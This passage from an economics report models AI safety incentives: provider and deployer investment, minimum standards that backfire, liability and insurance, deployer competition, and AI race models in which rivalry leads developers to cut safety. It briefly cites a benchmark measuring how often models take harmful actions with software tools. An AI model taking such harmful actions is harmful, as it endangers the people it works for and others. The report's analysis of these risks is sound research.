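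The provider, by contrast, trains too little. Its training helps all six agencies, but if it has half the bargaining power, it collects only half of what they save. It stops at 2.25 batches because the next batch would save the agencies about $200,000 in training of their own but earn the provider only $100,000, which is what the batch costs. The agencies would collectively gain by paying for more, but each bargains separately, after the provider has already invested.

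| | Provider's data (n) | Data each agency adds (k) | Effective data per product (k + √n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 2.25 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
| Highest joint profit | 9 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| Highest profit plus customers' gains | 9 | 7.8 | 10.8 |

In this example, the provider's low investment wastes money but does not make the products less safe, because the agencies make up the difference with their own training. If the agencies did no training, which can happen when there are many of them, the low investment would make the final products less safe.

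The table assumes a flat subscription fee. With a per-token fee, which is the usual arrangement for API customers, the provider would invest in only 1.08 batches. This fee raises the cost of each booking, so an agency loses more in business than the provider collects.

Tsoy argues that competition between providers would lower fees without changing safety investment, because a better alternative only changes how the gains are divided. That seems too optimistic if providers split the customers between them. If two providers in this example each served three of the six agencies, neither would do any training beyond the baseline.

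The bottom row of the table leaves out harm for which victims are not compensated. Suppose safety training reduces this harm in the same way as it reduces the agencies' own accident costs. If the harm is more than about 28% as large as those costs, the agencies invest too little instead of too much. If the two are equal, the best level is 14.7, compared with 12 in equilibrium. So competition among deployers can produce more safety than the companies would jointly choose, but still less than is best for society.

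### When a minimum standard lowers safety

A regulator might respond by setting a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. In its model, a general provider brings a technology to some level of safety, and a specialist deployer then raises it. In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety. The two agree on how to split the revenue before either invests, and each one's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

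With an even split, the specialist earns 0.5 for each unit of safety. Adding x units costs x², so the specialist stops at x = 0.25, where the marginal cost, 2x, reaches 0.5. This holds however much safety the provider has added. The provider also adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Suppose the law requires the specialist to deliver safety of at least 0.49. If the provider does nothing, the specialist must supply all 0.49 itself. That costs 0.240, and its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a small profit. The provider also receives 0.245 and has no costs, so it earns more by doing nothing than the 0.1875 it earned before. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

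More generally, a provider that does nothing earns half the minimum, which is more than 0.1875 when the minimum is above 0.375. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore lowers safety by up to a quarter. A lower minimum has no effect, and one above 0.5 raises safety, provided both providers can still cover their costs.

| Minimum standard | Provider's contribution | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
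|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the provider, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Both companies do better in the last row than with no standard. Each normally invests too little because it pays the full cost of its own work but gets half the revenue. Both would gain from a promise to do more, but neither could trust the other to keep it unless the law made it binding.

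These calculations keep the split even. In the paper's version of the 0.49 case, the companies renegotiate once they know the standard, and safety still falls. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard for the specialist backfires under any fixed split that gives both companies a share.

### Why the two models disagree

A minimum standard never lowers safety in Tsoy's model, partly because costs rise differently than in Laufer and colleagues' model. Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds 0.25 whatever the provider has done, so without a standard, a provider that cuts its own work lowers final safety and loses revenue. A standard forces the specialist to fill the gap, so the provider can cut back without that loss. In Tsoy's model, every batch of data costs the same, and the travel agencies top up to 12 batches whatever the provider does. A minimum of 11 would not change what they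 do. With a minimum of 15, they would each add three more batches, and the provider would not cut back.

How much the provider invests also depends on when it bargains. Laufer and colleagues' provider secures its share of revenue before deciding how much to invest, whereas Tsoy's invests first and bargains afterwards, so poor work reduces its fee. If Tsoy's provider cut its 2.25 batches to the baseline of 1, it would save $125,000. But the agencies would have to spend another $300,000 between them, and the provider would lose half that amount, $150,000, in fees.

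The models also differ on liability. In Tsoy's model, deployers pay for accidents, which gives them a reason to reach a certain level of safety even without a law. Laufer and colleagues include no accident costs, so the companies in their model invest in safety only to raise revenue or meet the legal minimum. Tsoy finds that if the law shifts part of the deployers' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees and nobody's investment changes. Adding new liability has a mixed effect, because it makes safety more valuable but the business less profitable.

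Tsoy's timing seems closer to the case of a firm choosing among finished models, while Laufer and colleagues' timing seems closer to that of a firm signing a long contract before the provider trains its next model. A regulator that doesn't know which case applies can still avoid the trap by requiring the provider to maintain at least its current effort.

A safety standard that applies only to the provider may save money without improving safety. If the law required nine batches in the travel example, each agency would add 1.5 fewer of its own. The agencies would gain $450,000 and the provider would lose $225,000, but the products would be as safe as before. Very strict standards can also drive companies out of the market or keep new ones from entering.

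### When customers cannot see safety

Suppose a deployer can spend $1 per customer to prevent an average of $3 in harm to that customer. Customers who can see the difference will pay up to $3 more for the safer product. If they can't see it, a deployer that spends the dollar is at a disadvantage against competitors that don't, as in the earlier example of releasing a model before testing it fully. Liability can correct this if the deployer expects to pay for more than a third of the harm, since the precaution then costs less than the claims it prevents.

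Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the economics of product liability and finds that competition can lead companies to take more or less care. When products are close substitutes, companies may compete for customers on safety and even spend too much on it. When products are very different, each company behaves more like a monopolist and may spend too little. More competitors also mean fewer sales for each company, which makes fixed spending on safety harder to recover. The same effect appears in Tsoy's model, where each travel agency would reach a level of 16 instead of 12 if there were two agencies instead of six.

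A company's reputation can partly replace direct knowledge of its products, but Trout reports that this works less well as the number of competitors grows. Reputation also does little for people who are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images that AI generates without the victim's consent. The victim did not choose the product and cannot punish the company by switching.

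### Do customers pay for safety?

Some users say they would pay for more privacy. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants and asked them to choose between hypothetical subscriptions. They valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month. That is a lot compared with the price of a typical subscription, but people often pay less than they say they would. Privacy is also easier to describe in a list of features than a low rate of bad advice is.

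Trust has not simply translated into market share. Among people who ranked both, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Claude for 7%. Among people who knew of Claude but did not use it, 41% put it in their top three for trust, compared with 76% of its users. Zou concludes that users learn to trust Claude by using it, but part of the gap probably exists because people are more likely to use a provider they already trust.

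More expensive models seem safer in at least one test. *Lumen-bench* (2026) measured how often models took harmful actions when they could use software tools, and the most expensive group had the lowest median rate. But expensive models also tend to be more capable, so buyers may be paying for capability and getting safety along with it. *Proof Before Premium*, a survey of 581 people by the software marketplace G2, is consistent with this. When asked what justifies spending on AI, 64% chose efficiency and only 5% chose accuracy and quality. The survey is weak evidence, though, because safety was not a separate option.

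### Who pays when something goes wrong

In Tsoy's model, deployers invest because accidents cost them money. For real deployers, *RealHarm* (2025) found reputational damage in almost 90% of the incidents it reviewed. About a fifth of those cases were severe, and the deployer often took the system offline. The collection includes only publicly reported failures, so it overstates how often failures damage reputations. Direct financial loss was the main harm to the deployer in just two cases, although individual penalties can be substantial. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) describes a Californian law firm that had to pay $31,000 for submitting invented legal citations.

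Lawsuits seem to have put little pressure on most deployers so far. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports that deployers barely appear in a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared AI incidents with the risks the companies involved had disclosed to investors. The disclosures covered half of the matched incidents, and system failures far more often than harm to society. The paper suggests that disclosure comes to reflect incidents only where someone can hold the company to account. If spending on safety follows the same pattern, companies will neglect harms to outsiders.

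European law will soon make some of these costs harder to avoid. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive on defective products. Under it, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries even if it was not at fault. This strict liability does not cover money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for instance, leaves its customers to bear its AI agent's losses.

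The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, including how to divide responsibility between providers and deployers. Lawmakers disagree about whether to revive such rules, as *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports. The EU has also postponed its minimum standards for many high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

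Insurance changes these incentives again. Many firms have had "silent" cover for AI, meaning their ordinary business policies did not mention AI and so might pay for its accidents. If such policies paid three quarters of the travel agencies' accident costs, and premiums did not depend on chatbot safety, b would fall from $1 to $0.25 and the agencies would cut their safety level from 12 to 6.

American insurers are now withdrawing some of this cover. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusions insurers have filed. An exclusion shifts the cost of accidents back to the deployer, which should encourage care, but only if the deployer knows about the exclusion. In *Why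 your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) warns insurance brokers that most of their clients haven't checked whether they're covered.

Firms can buy specialist insurance for AI risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a $50 million policy from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is tied to a safety audit, and a $25 million policy from Armilla. An audit could show customers how safe an AI system is when they cannot judge this for themselves. Trout, who works for the first company, considers this one of the more useful things insurers can do about accidents that harm customers, but expects insurance to have a limited overall effect on such accidents.

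Deployers with the fewest assets will probably not buy insurance voluntarily. A start-up with $50,000 in the bank loses no more from a $1 million claim than from a $50,000 one, so it has little reason to insure the other $950,000 unless the law or a customer requires it.

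## Does adding providers make users better off?

The travel agencies in the safety example all depended on one AI provider. If a second provider offered an equally good model, each agency could threaten to switch, and the first provider would have to charge less or offer more. The usual argument for more competitors is that they bring lower prices, more choice and pressure to improve.

### Prices, choice and improvement

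Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of intelligence has dropped roughly a thousandfold. Competition is only one of the causes. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, a blog post by asator, also lists better model designs and more efficient hardware. Both would have cut a monopolist's costs too, though a monopolist would have had less reason to pass on the savings.

Demirer and colleagues reported in late 2025 that the average price customers paid, weighted by usage, had stayed fairly flat, presumably because buyers kept moving to newer and better models. Their preliminary estimates suggest that a 10% price cut raises usage by slightly more than 10% in the short run, so total spending hardly changes.

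The evidence on choice and improvement is also favourable. Demirer and colleagues find that no model dominates every kind of use, and that the leading models and their makers change often. A provider that stops improving can therefore expect to lose its place. But competition has not made prices converge. According to *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a blog post by the investor whoisnnamdi, models with similar benchmark scores can differ in price up to 100-fold, and some of the expensive ones still attract a lot of use.

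### When a new model makes deployers alike

*Market Games for Generative Models* shows how a new model can leave users slightly worse off. In its game, several deployers each offer one model from a shared pool. Users belong to groups, and each model has a quality score for each group. Users choose the deployer whose model scores highest for them, splitting evenly between deployers that tie. A deployer earns its model's score for each user it wins.

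User welfare is the average score users receive. As in the market-share game, it equals the competitors' combined payoff, so deployers that pooled their profits would choose what is best for users.

If all N deployers offer the same model, each earns 1/N of that model's average score. A deployer that switches to another model gets all the users whom that model serves better, and no others. The deployers stay with the same model if no deployer would earn more by switching. When the scores are all about equal, a group gets its preferred model only if it makes up more than roughly 1/N of users, which is nearly the 1/m rule from the library example.

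The paper's main example has two deployers and two equally large groups. At first, only models 1 and 2 exist.

| | Score for group A | Score for group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.625 |
| Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.825 |
| Model 3 (new) | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

If both deployers offer model 2, each earns about 0.41. One of them can earn 0.45 by switching to model 1 and winning all of group A. The other then keeps group B and earns 0.40, which is more than it would earn by also offering model 1. User welfare is then 0.85, because group A gets 0.90 and group B gets 0.80. One deployer offers model 1 despite its poor average because it is the best model for half the users. If model 1 had the same average but were not the best model for either group, both deployers would offer model 2.

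Model 3 is slightly better than model 1 for group A and nearly as good as model 2 for group B. Both deployers now offer it and earn 0.42 each. A deployer that returned to model 2 would win group B but earn only 0.40. Group A gains 0.01 and group B loses 0.03, so user welfare falls to 0.84.

It could have risen to 0.855 if one deployer had offered model 2 and the other model 3. But the deployer offering model 2 would have lost 0.02, while its rival would have gained 0.035.

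The loss is small, and it depends on each deployer offering only one model, but Cursor lets users choose among many models. If adding a model cost nothing, both deployers could offer all three, and users would get the full 0.855.

### When a new deployer does harm

A new deployer cannot hurt users directly if prices stay the same and the existing deployers keep their models, because users can ignore it. Any harm must come from how the existing deployers react.

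Suppose 45% of users speak English, 40% Spanish and 15% Portuguese. One model scores 0.90 in English, another 0.85 in Spanish, and a bilingual one 0.80 in both Spanish and Portuguese. Each scores zero in the other languages. Two deployers settle on the English and bilingual models, which gives user welfare of 0.845.

A third deployer does best by entering with the Spanish model, which wins all the Spanish speakers. The bilingual deployer now has only the Portuguese speakers and earns 0.12. It can earn about 0.20 by switching to the English model and sharing the English speakers. No model then serves the Portuguese speakers, so the Spanish deployer switches to the bilingual model and wins them as well. One of the two English deployers can then earn more by switching to the Spanish model, and the cycle starts again.

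| Models on offer | User welfare |
|---|---|
| Before entry: English, bilingual | 0.845 |
| Stage 1: English, bilingual, Spanish | 0.865 |
| Stage 2: English, English, Spanish | 0.745 |
| Stage 3: English, English, bilingual | 0.845 |

If the three stages last equally long, average welfare is about 0.818, lower than with two deployers. Users gain from the third deployer only if stage 1 lasts more than five times as long as stage 2.

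*Market Games for Generative Models* did not find this kind of harm when it added deployers. In its experiment with five variants of an image generator and six groups of users, user welfare rose as the number of deployers grew from one to six, although it never reached the best possible level. The researchers also trained a new model in two different ways to win users from the existing ones. One version replaced the best existing model and raised welfare, while the other only came close to the best model and lowered welfare. So harm seems possible, but the experiment gives no reason to expect it whenever a competitor arrives.

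### Why a newcomer may need less data

A new provider has to build a model good enough to win users, usually with less data than established companies have. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) argue in *Safety vs. Performance* that stricter safety demands on an established company can offset this disadvantage. A large company whose model behaves dangerously attracts regulators and bad publicity, whereas a small one may escape notice. The large company therefore gives up some performance for safety, for example by making its model more cautious.

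In the model, each company labels a fraction α of its training data with the most useful answers and the rest with the safest ones, then fits a linear model to the mixture. With unlimited data, the company's performance error is (1 − α)²L and its safety error is α²L, where L measures how far apart the two kinds of answer are.

Suppose L = 1 and the incumbent's safety error must not exceed 0.64. The incumbent then sets α at 0.8, and its performance error cannot fall below 0.04 however much data it collects. A newcomer with no safety limit can label all its data for usefulness, so its performance error falls in proportion to N^(−0.34), where N is the number of examples and the exponent comes from measurements of language models. The table shows how many examples the newcomer needs to match the incumbent.

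| Incumbent's examples | Newcomer's examples |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | about 580 |
| 10,000 | about 3,200 |
| 100,000 | about 13,000 |
| Unlimited | about 13,000 |

The theory determines these numbers only up to constant factors, set to 1 here, so their pattern matters more than their sizes. The amount of data the newcomer needs grows as the incumbent's data raised to a power that falls from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0. If the incumbent has ten times as much data, the newcomer needs ten times as much at first, then about 5.6 times as much, and finally no more. In the middle range, the safe answers act like noise when the incumbent tries to learn the useful ones. The incumbent has to fit its data less closely to avoid learning this noise, so each new example helps it less.

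The amount of data a newcomer needs to enter depends heavily on the incumbent's safety limit. When the incumbent has unlimited data, raising its permitted safety error from 0.64 to 0.81 increases the newcomer's requirement from about 13,000 examples to about 760,000. A newcomer with its own safety limit can enter with a finite amount of data if its limit is looser than the incumbent's. But as the two limits converge, each halving of the remaining difference in achievable performance multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8 at first, and later by 15 or more.

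These results depend on a real conflict between safety and performance. If one model could be best at both, an incumbent with unlimited data would lose no users. The conflict is plausible for requests for dangerous information, but less so for reliability, which most customers want. The most expensive models in *Lumen-bench* also have good safety records, which would be surprising if safety always reduced performance. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that every user chooses the model with the best overall performance, and they study only whether a newcomer can enter, not whether it survives. A newcomer that succeeds will presumably attract the same scrutiny as the incumbent.

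Entry of this kind does not clearly benefit users either. The newcomer attracts users by being less safe, and Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom. Some of the harm may fall on people who don't use the model. The number of developers may also affect the risk of catastrophe.

### What keeps newcomers out

Computing power is probably a bigger obstacle than data. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), a think-tank commentary, cites an estimate that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon would spend $610 billion on capital investment in 2026, about three times the 2024 amount. Even Apple chose to use Google's models rather than build its own at that scale. Brookings also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held almost 90% of the business market at the end of 2025. The growing number of developers is therefore a poor guide to how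 many can compete at the top, although SpaceXAI's recent gains among Ramp's clients suggest that other companies can still join the leading group.

User data may give incumbents a further advantage, even if the feedback loop from ordinary conversations is weak. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) point out that established software companies may control access to data that AI products need. These companies may also control the phones and office programs through which people reach those products, so a newcomer with a good model can fail if it cannot reach users.

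Switching costs matter more as customers build agents into their systems. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year for AI and would have to spend $50,000 to move its agents to another provider. Switching to a newcomer that charges 20% less would save $20,000 a year, so the firm would need two and a half years to recover the cost of moving. Few firms would plan that far ahead when models and prices change every few months.

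A leading provider may also use its best model to speed up its own research. Suppose this makes its research 50% faster, while a rival three months behind continues at the old pace. After a year, the leader has made 18 months' worth of progress and the rival 12, so the gap has grown from three months to nine. The leader can protect this advantage by not selling the model, but rivals could still catch up through distillation or by developing similar tools.

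### Providers that compete with their own deployers

Deployers take a risk when they rely on a model whose provider also sells a competing product. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude to the maker of Cursor and competes with Cursor through its own coding tool, Claude Code. According to Brookings, Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools in early 2026 and together held over 70% of it.

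In 2025, Anthropic cut off access to Claude for another coding tool, Windsurf, after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic later blocked OpenAI and xAI from using its models. Its terms forbid customers from using Claude to "build a competing product or service", a restriction that could cover many deployers. Google and OpenAI have narrower terms aimed at competing models.

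A provider gains from cutting off a deployer only if enough of the deployer's customers move to the provider's own product. Suppose a provider earns $8 a month for each customer of an independent coding tool and would earn $15 if that customer used the provider's tool. Cutting off the independent tool raises the provider's earnings only if more than 8/15 of those customers, or about 53%, switch to the provider's tool. If the independent company can switch to an equally good model, most customers will probably stay with it, and the provider will earn less than before.

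Brookings doubts that cutting off deployers works well at present, because several closed models are about equally good at coding and deployers can also turn to cheap open models from China. Even if all the closed providers refused to serve the same deployers, those deployers could still use the open models. Open models thus protect deployers as well as holding down prices, though open publication has other effects in a race between developers.

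A provider can also favour its own product without cutting rivals off, for example by giving their products slower service. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) call for laws against unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality. They would also stop providers from using deployers' data to copy the deployers' products. They do not propose banning providers from selling applications. That seems right, because users gain when a provider makes a better product. In the United States, refusing to deal with a competitor is not necessarily illegal, even for a monopolist. The European Union's Digital Markets Act prohibits many kinds of self-preference, but the European Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

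### Market power and displaced workers

High AI prices can also hurt people who never buy AI. Athey and Scott Morton study a country that imports AI from a foreign monopolist, which charges each firm a fixed fee for access and another fee for each unit of use. Firms in one sector can use the AI to replace their unskilled workers, who must then find jobs in another sector. As more workers move there, their wages fall.

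Suppose AI displaces a worker whose wage then falls from $100 to $80 a day, and she spends half her income on goods from the automated sector. If providers compete and the price of those goods falls by 20%, her $80 buys what about $89 bought before AI. If a monopolist raises its fees until the goods are only 5% cheaper than before AI, her $80 buys what about $82 did. The lower wage hurts her in both cases, and the monopolist's higher prices add about $7 a day to her loss.

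The access fee raises the fixed cost of running a firm, so fewer firms enter. If it doubles the fixed cost and national income stays the same, the number of firms halves. When consumers see the firms' products as fairly close substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 5), this loss of variety hurts them as much as a 19% price rise.

In standard models, a higher AI price helps displaced workers because firms hire some of them back. The double harm occurs when a price rise brings back few or no jobs and displaced workers spend enough on the automated sector's goods for the prices of those goods to matter. In Athey and Scott Morton's main model, firms automate completely or not at all, so a higher AI price restores no jobs until it makes AI unprofitable.

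The result also depends on the sector that takes in the unskilled workers. They are most likely to suffer twice if that sector can easily substitute skilled and unskilled workers for each other. If it needs both in nearly fixed proportions, higher AI fees may help them, because skilled workers return from the automated sector and increase demand for unskilled workers. The model also assumes that the monopolist's profits go abroad, which leaves the country with less income to spend or redistribute. This assumption fits countries that import AI better than it fits the United States.

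*Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about prices. It finds that a company mainly concerned with protecting jobs should at first charge more than the profit-maximising price, especially if its AI may displace low-income workers. A company that values both profit and overall welfare should price closer to cost. The two papers are compatible if a high price delays automation but does little for workers firms have already replaced.

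Regulators could cap AI fees where competition is weak, but if they capped only one fee, the monopolist would raise the other. Athey and Scott Morton therefore recommend regulating both, while warning that tight limits could weaken the incentive to develop better AI. More providers could also lower fees, which would bring the worker in the example from $82 back to about $89. For her to get back to $100, the automated sector's prices would have to fall by 36%, or she would need a better-paid job.

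## When does rivalry make developers trade safety for speed?

New providers tend to lower prices, but they can also push developers to rush. Precautions take time, money and computing power. If the first developer to build a much more powerful system would gain a lasting lead, each developer has a reason to skimp on precautions, and a resulting accident could harm everyone. In most formal models of this trade-off, rivalry can raise the risk. The cause differs between models, so they also differ on whether mergers, liability or release rules would help.

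### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e*, called enmity, is 0 if the team does not care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

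Suppose team A has a capability of 1.6, team B has 1.2, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A chose full safety, its score would be 0.6, and B could win with a safety level just below 0.6. B would do so, since a chance of success of almost 60% is better than losing. A therefore has to cut its safety to 0.4, the level at which B can no longer gain by overtaking it. A's score is then 1.2, which B could match only by taking no precautions at all. A wins, but the risk of disaster is 60%, even though A started well ahead.

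In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.5, A could choose a safety level of 0.8, and the risk would fall to 20%. This is because B would get something from A's success and so would be less willing to take risks.

Now suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and each team knows only its own. In equilibrium, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2. If its rival follows this rule, the rival's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so a team that chooses safety level *s* wins with probability *x* − *s*. Its expected payoff is *s*(*x* − *s*), which is highest at *s* = *x*/2. Team A then chooses 0.8, and the risk is 20% instead of 60%.

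If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, both choose full safety. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by about half a point, too little to make the cut worthwhile. The table gives the average risk of disaster for these numbers, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
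| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

More knowledge and more teams both raise the risk here, but not in every case. When enmity is low and capability matters little, the risk can be lower if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. More teams can lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. If capabilities range up to 10 instead of 2, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety then, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

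### When knowing a rival's position lowers the risk

The highest score always wins in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so even a tiny lead is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete, and a state that leads by a margin *k* wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*mk*)),

where e is the usual mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 2, 65% when it is 6, and over 99% when it is 50.

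In the paper's main comparison, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. Knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous than secrecy does when *m* is above about 6, and safer when *m* is below that. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, whatever *m* is. States that discover they are closely matched cut safety drastically if a small lead decides the race, but have little reason to if the outcome depends mostly on luck.

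Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case fits the model but doesn't test it, because the researchers chose their examples to illustrate the model.

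How decisive a lead is in AI is unclear. The lead changes often, which suggests a low *m*, but *m* would be much higher if a leader could use its best model to speed up its own research. Public leaderboards would then be more dangerous than they are today, because they show rivals how close they are.

### Dividing resources among more firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

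A simplified version, with assumptions and numbers chosen for this report, shows how this can happen. An industry that spent all its resources on speed would reach AGI in one year on average, and one that spent half would take two years. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's spending on speed. The chance of doom is the fraction of the winner's own resources that it spent on speed. If AGI is safe, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the other firms get 0, while doom gives every firm −1. Firms discount future payoffs at 5% a year.

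| Firms | Spending on speed, and chance of doom | Average years to AGI | Expected value of AGI to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 8.6 | +0.77 |
| 2 | 21% | 4.7 | +0.18 |
| 3 | 25% | 4.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 28% | 3.6 | −0.13 |

A lone firm hurries only because it wants AGI sooner, but a firm with rivals also hurries to beat them, and this motive grows with the number of rivals. If a firm spends 10% more on speed, its chance of winning rises in relative terms by about 5% with one rival and about 8% with four. The extra danger if it wins is the same in both cases.

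With more than three firms, the arrival of AGI has a negative expected value for each firm, yet all of them keep racing. If one of the five firms dropped out, it would still face a 28% chance of catastrophe but would have no chance of winning the prize, so its expected value would fall from −0.13 to −0.28. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026): a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

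Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of doom reverses at this critical number of firms. In the example, this happens because firms differ in whether they want AGI to arrive. When AGI is good for firms on average, they hurry partly to have it sooner. Extra resources bring it sooner anyway, so this motive weakens and firms spend a larger fraction of their resources on safety.

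When AGI is bad for firms on average, each firm has some reason to hold back to delay it. But if its rivals have more resources, they will build it soon whatever the firm does, so holding back achieves less. Doubling every firm's resources lowers the chance of doom from 21.4% to 20.8% with two firms but raises it from 27.8% to 28.2% with five. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between two firms slightly more dangerous, even as it slowed the race.

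*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the prospect of even an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter firms from deploying early. Every firm suffers the same loss whoever causes it, so the loss cancels out when a firm decides how early to deploy. In the example above, by contrast, a larger loss makes firms more careful, because a firm's own spending on safety affects the risk if it wins. The loss cancels out completely only when a firm believes that its own conduct doesn't affect the danger.

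These incentives can also explain why developers ask for regulation while racing. In September 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported such an appeal from one of the leading companies. A firm in the five-firm race could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose if it slowed down alone. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that firms may support common rules because the rules reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals.

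### Releasing too early

A developer must also decide when to release a finished model. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can each release in the first of two periods or wait. Releasing a model reveals whether it is safe, and the firm withdraws an unsafe one after the first period. A firm that waits can test its model privately, but the test may miss a danger. The two models may share flaws. A firm that causes an accident pays for only part of the harm. If one firm releases first and its rival joins later, the first keeps more than half the market.

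Suppose a safe model earns $100 million per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an accident costs that firm $100 million in liability. Firms that release together split both the profits and the liability. The models are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 55% chance that they are unsafe. Testing always reveals the truth, and a firm that releases early keeps 90% of the market. The table shows expected profits in millions of dollars, with firm A's listed first.

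| | B releases early | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases early** | 17.5, 17.5 | 30.5, 4.5 |
| **A waits** | 4.5, 30.5 | 22.5, 22.5 |

If both firms wait, the models have a 45% chance of being safe, in which case each firm earns $50 million in the second period, for an average of $22.5 million. If only A releases early, it earns $100 million and then $90 million if its model is safe, but loses $100 million if the model is unsafe, for an average of $30.5 million. B then has a 45% chance of earning $10 million.

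Each firm does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both release early and earn $17.5 million. They learn nothing from early release that they would not have learned from a test. Choi and colleagues call this outcome a race to the bottom because joint profit would be highest if neither released early.

This result depends on the size of the first-mover advantage. If a firm that released early kept only 60% of the market, both firms would wait. If it kept between about 61% and 72%, there would be two equilibria, and each firm would release early only if it expected the other to. Choi and colleagues describe this as fear of missing out.

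Similarity between the models also adds to the pressure to release early. A head start is valuable only if the rival's model also turns out to be safe, which is more likely when the models are alike. If the risks in the example were independent, both firms waiting would also be an equilibrium, as well as both releasing early.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

Competition can also make firms too slow. Suppose the models have a 60% chance of being unsafe, a test catches only 80% of unsafe models, and an early firm keeps just 55% of the market.

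| | B releases early | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases early** | 10, 10 | 2, 18 |
| **A waits** | 18, 2 | 9.2, 9.2 |

Because the two firms' models have the same flaws, a firm that waits while its rival releases learns for certain whether its own model is safe. It enters only if the rival's model proved safe, and still wins 45% of the market. Neither firm wants to go first and give the other this information, so both wait. Their own tests sometimes miss a danger, and each firm ends up with $9.2 million instead of the $10 million it could have had if both had released together.

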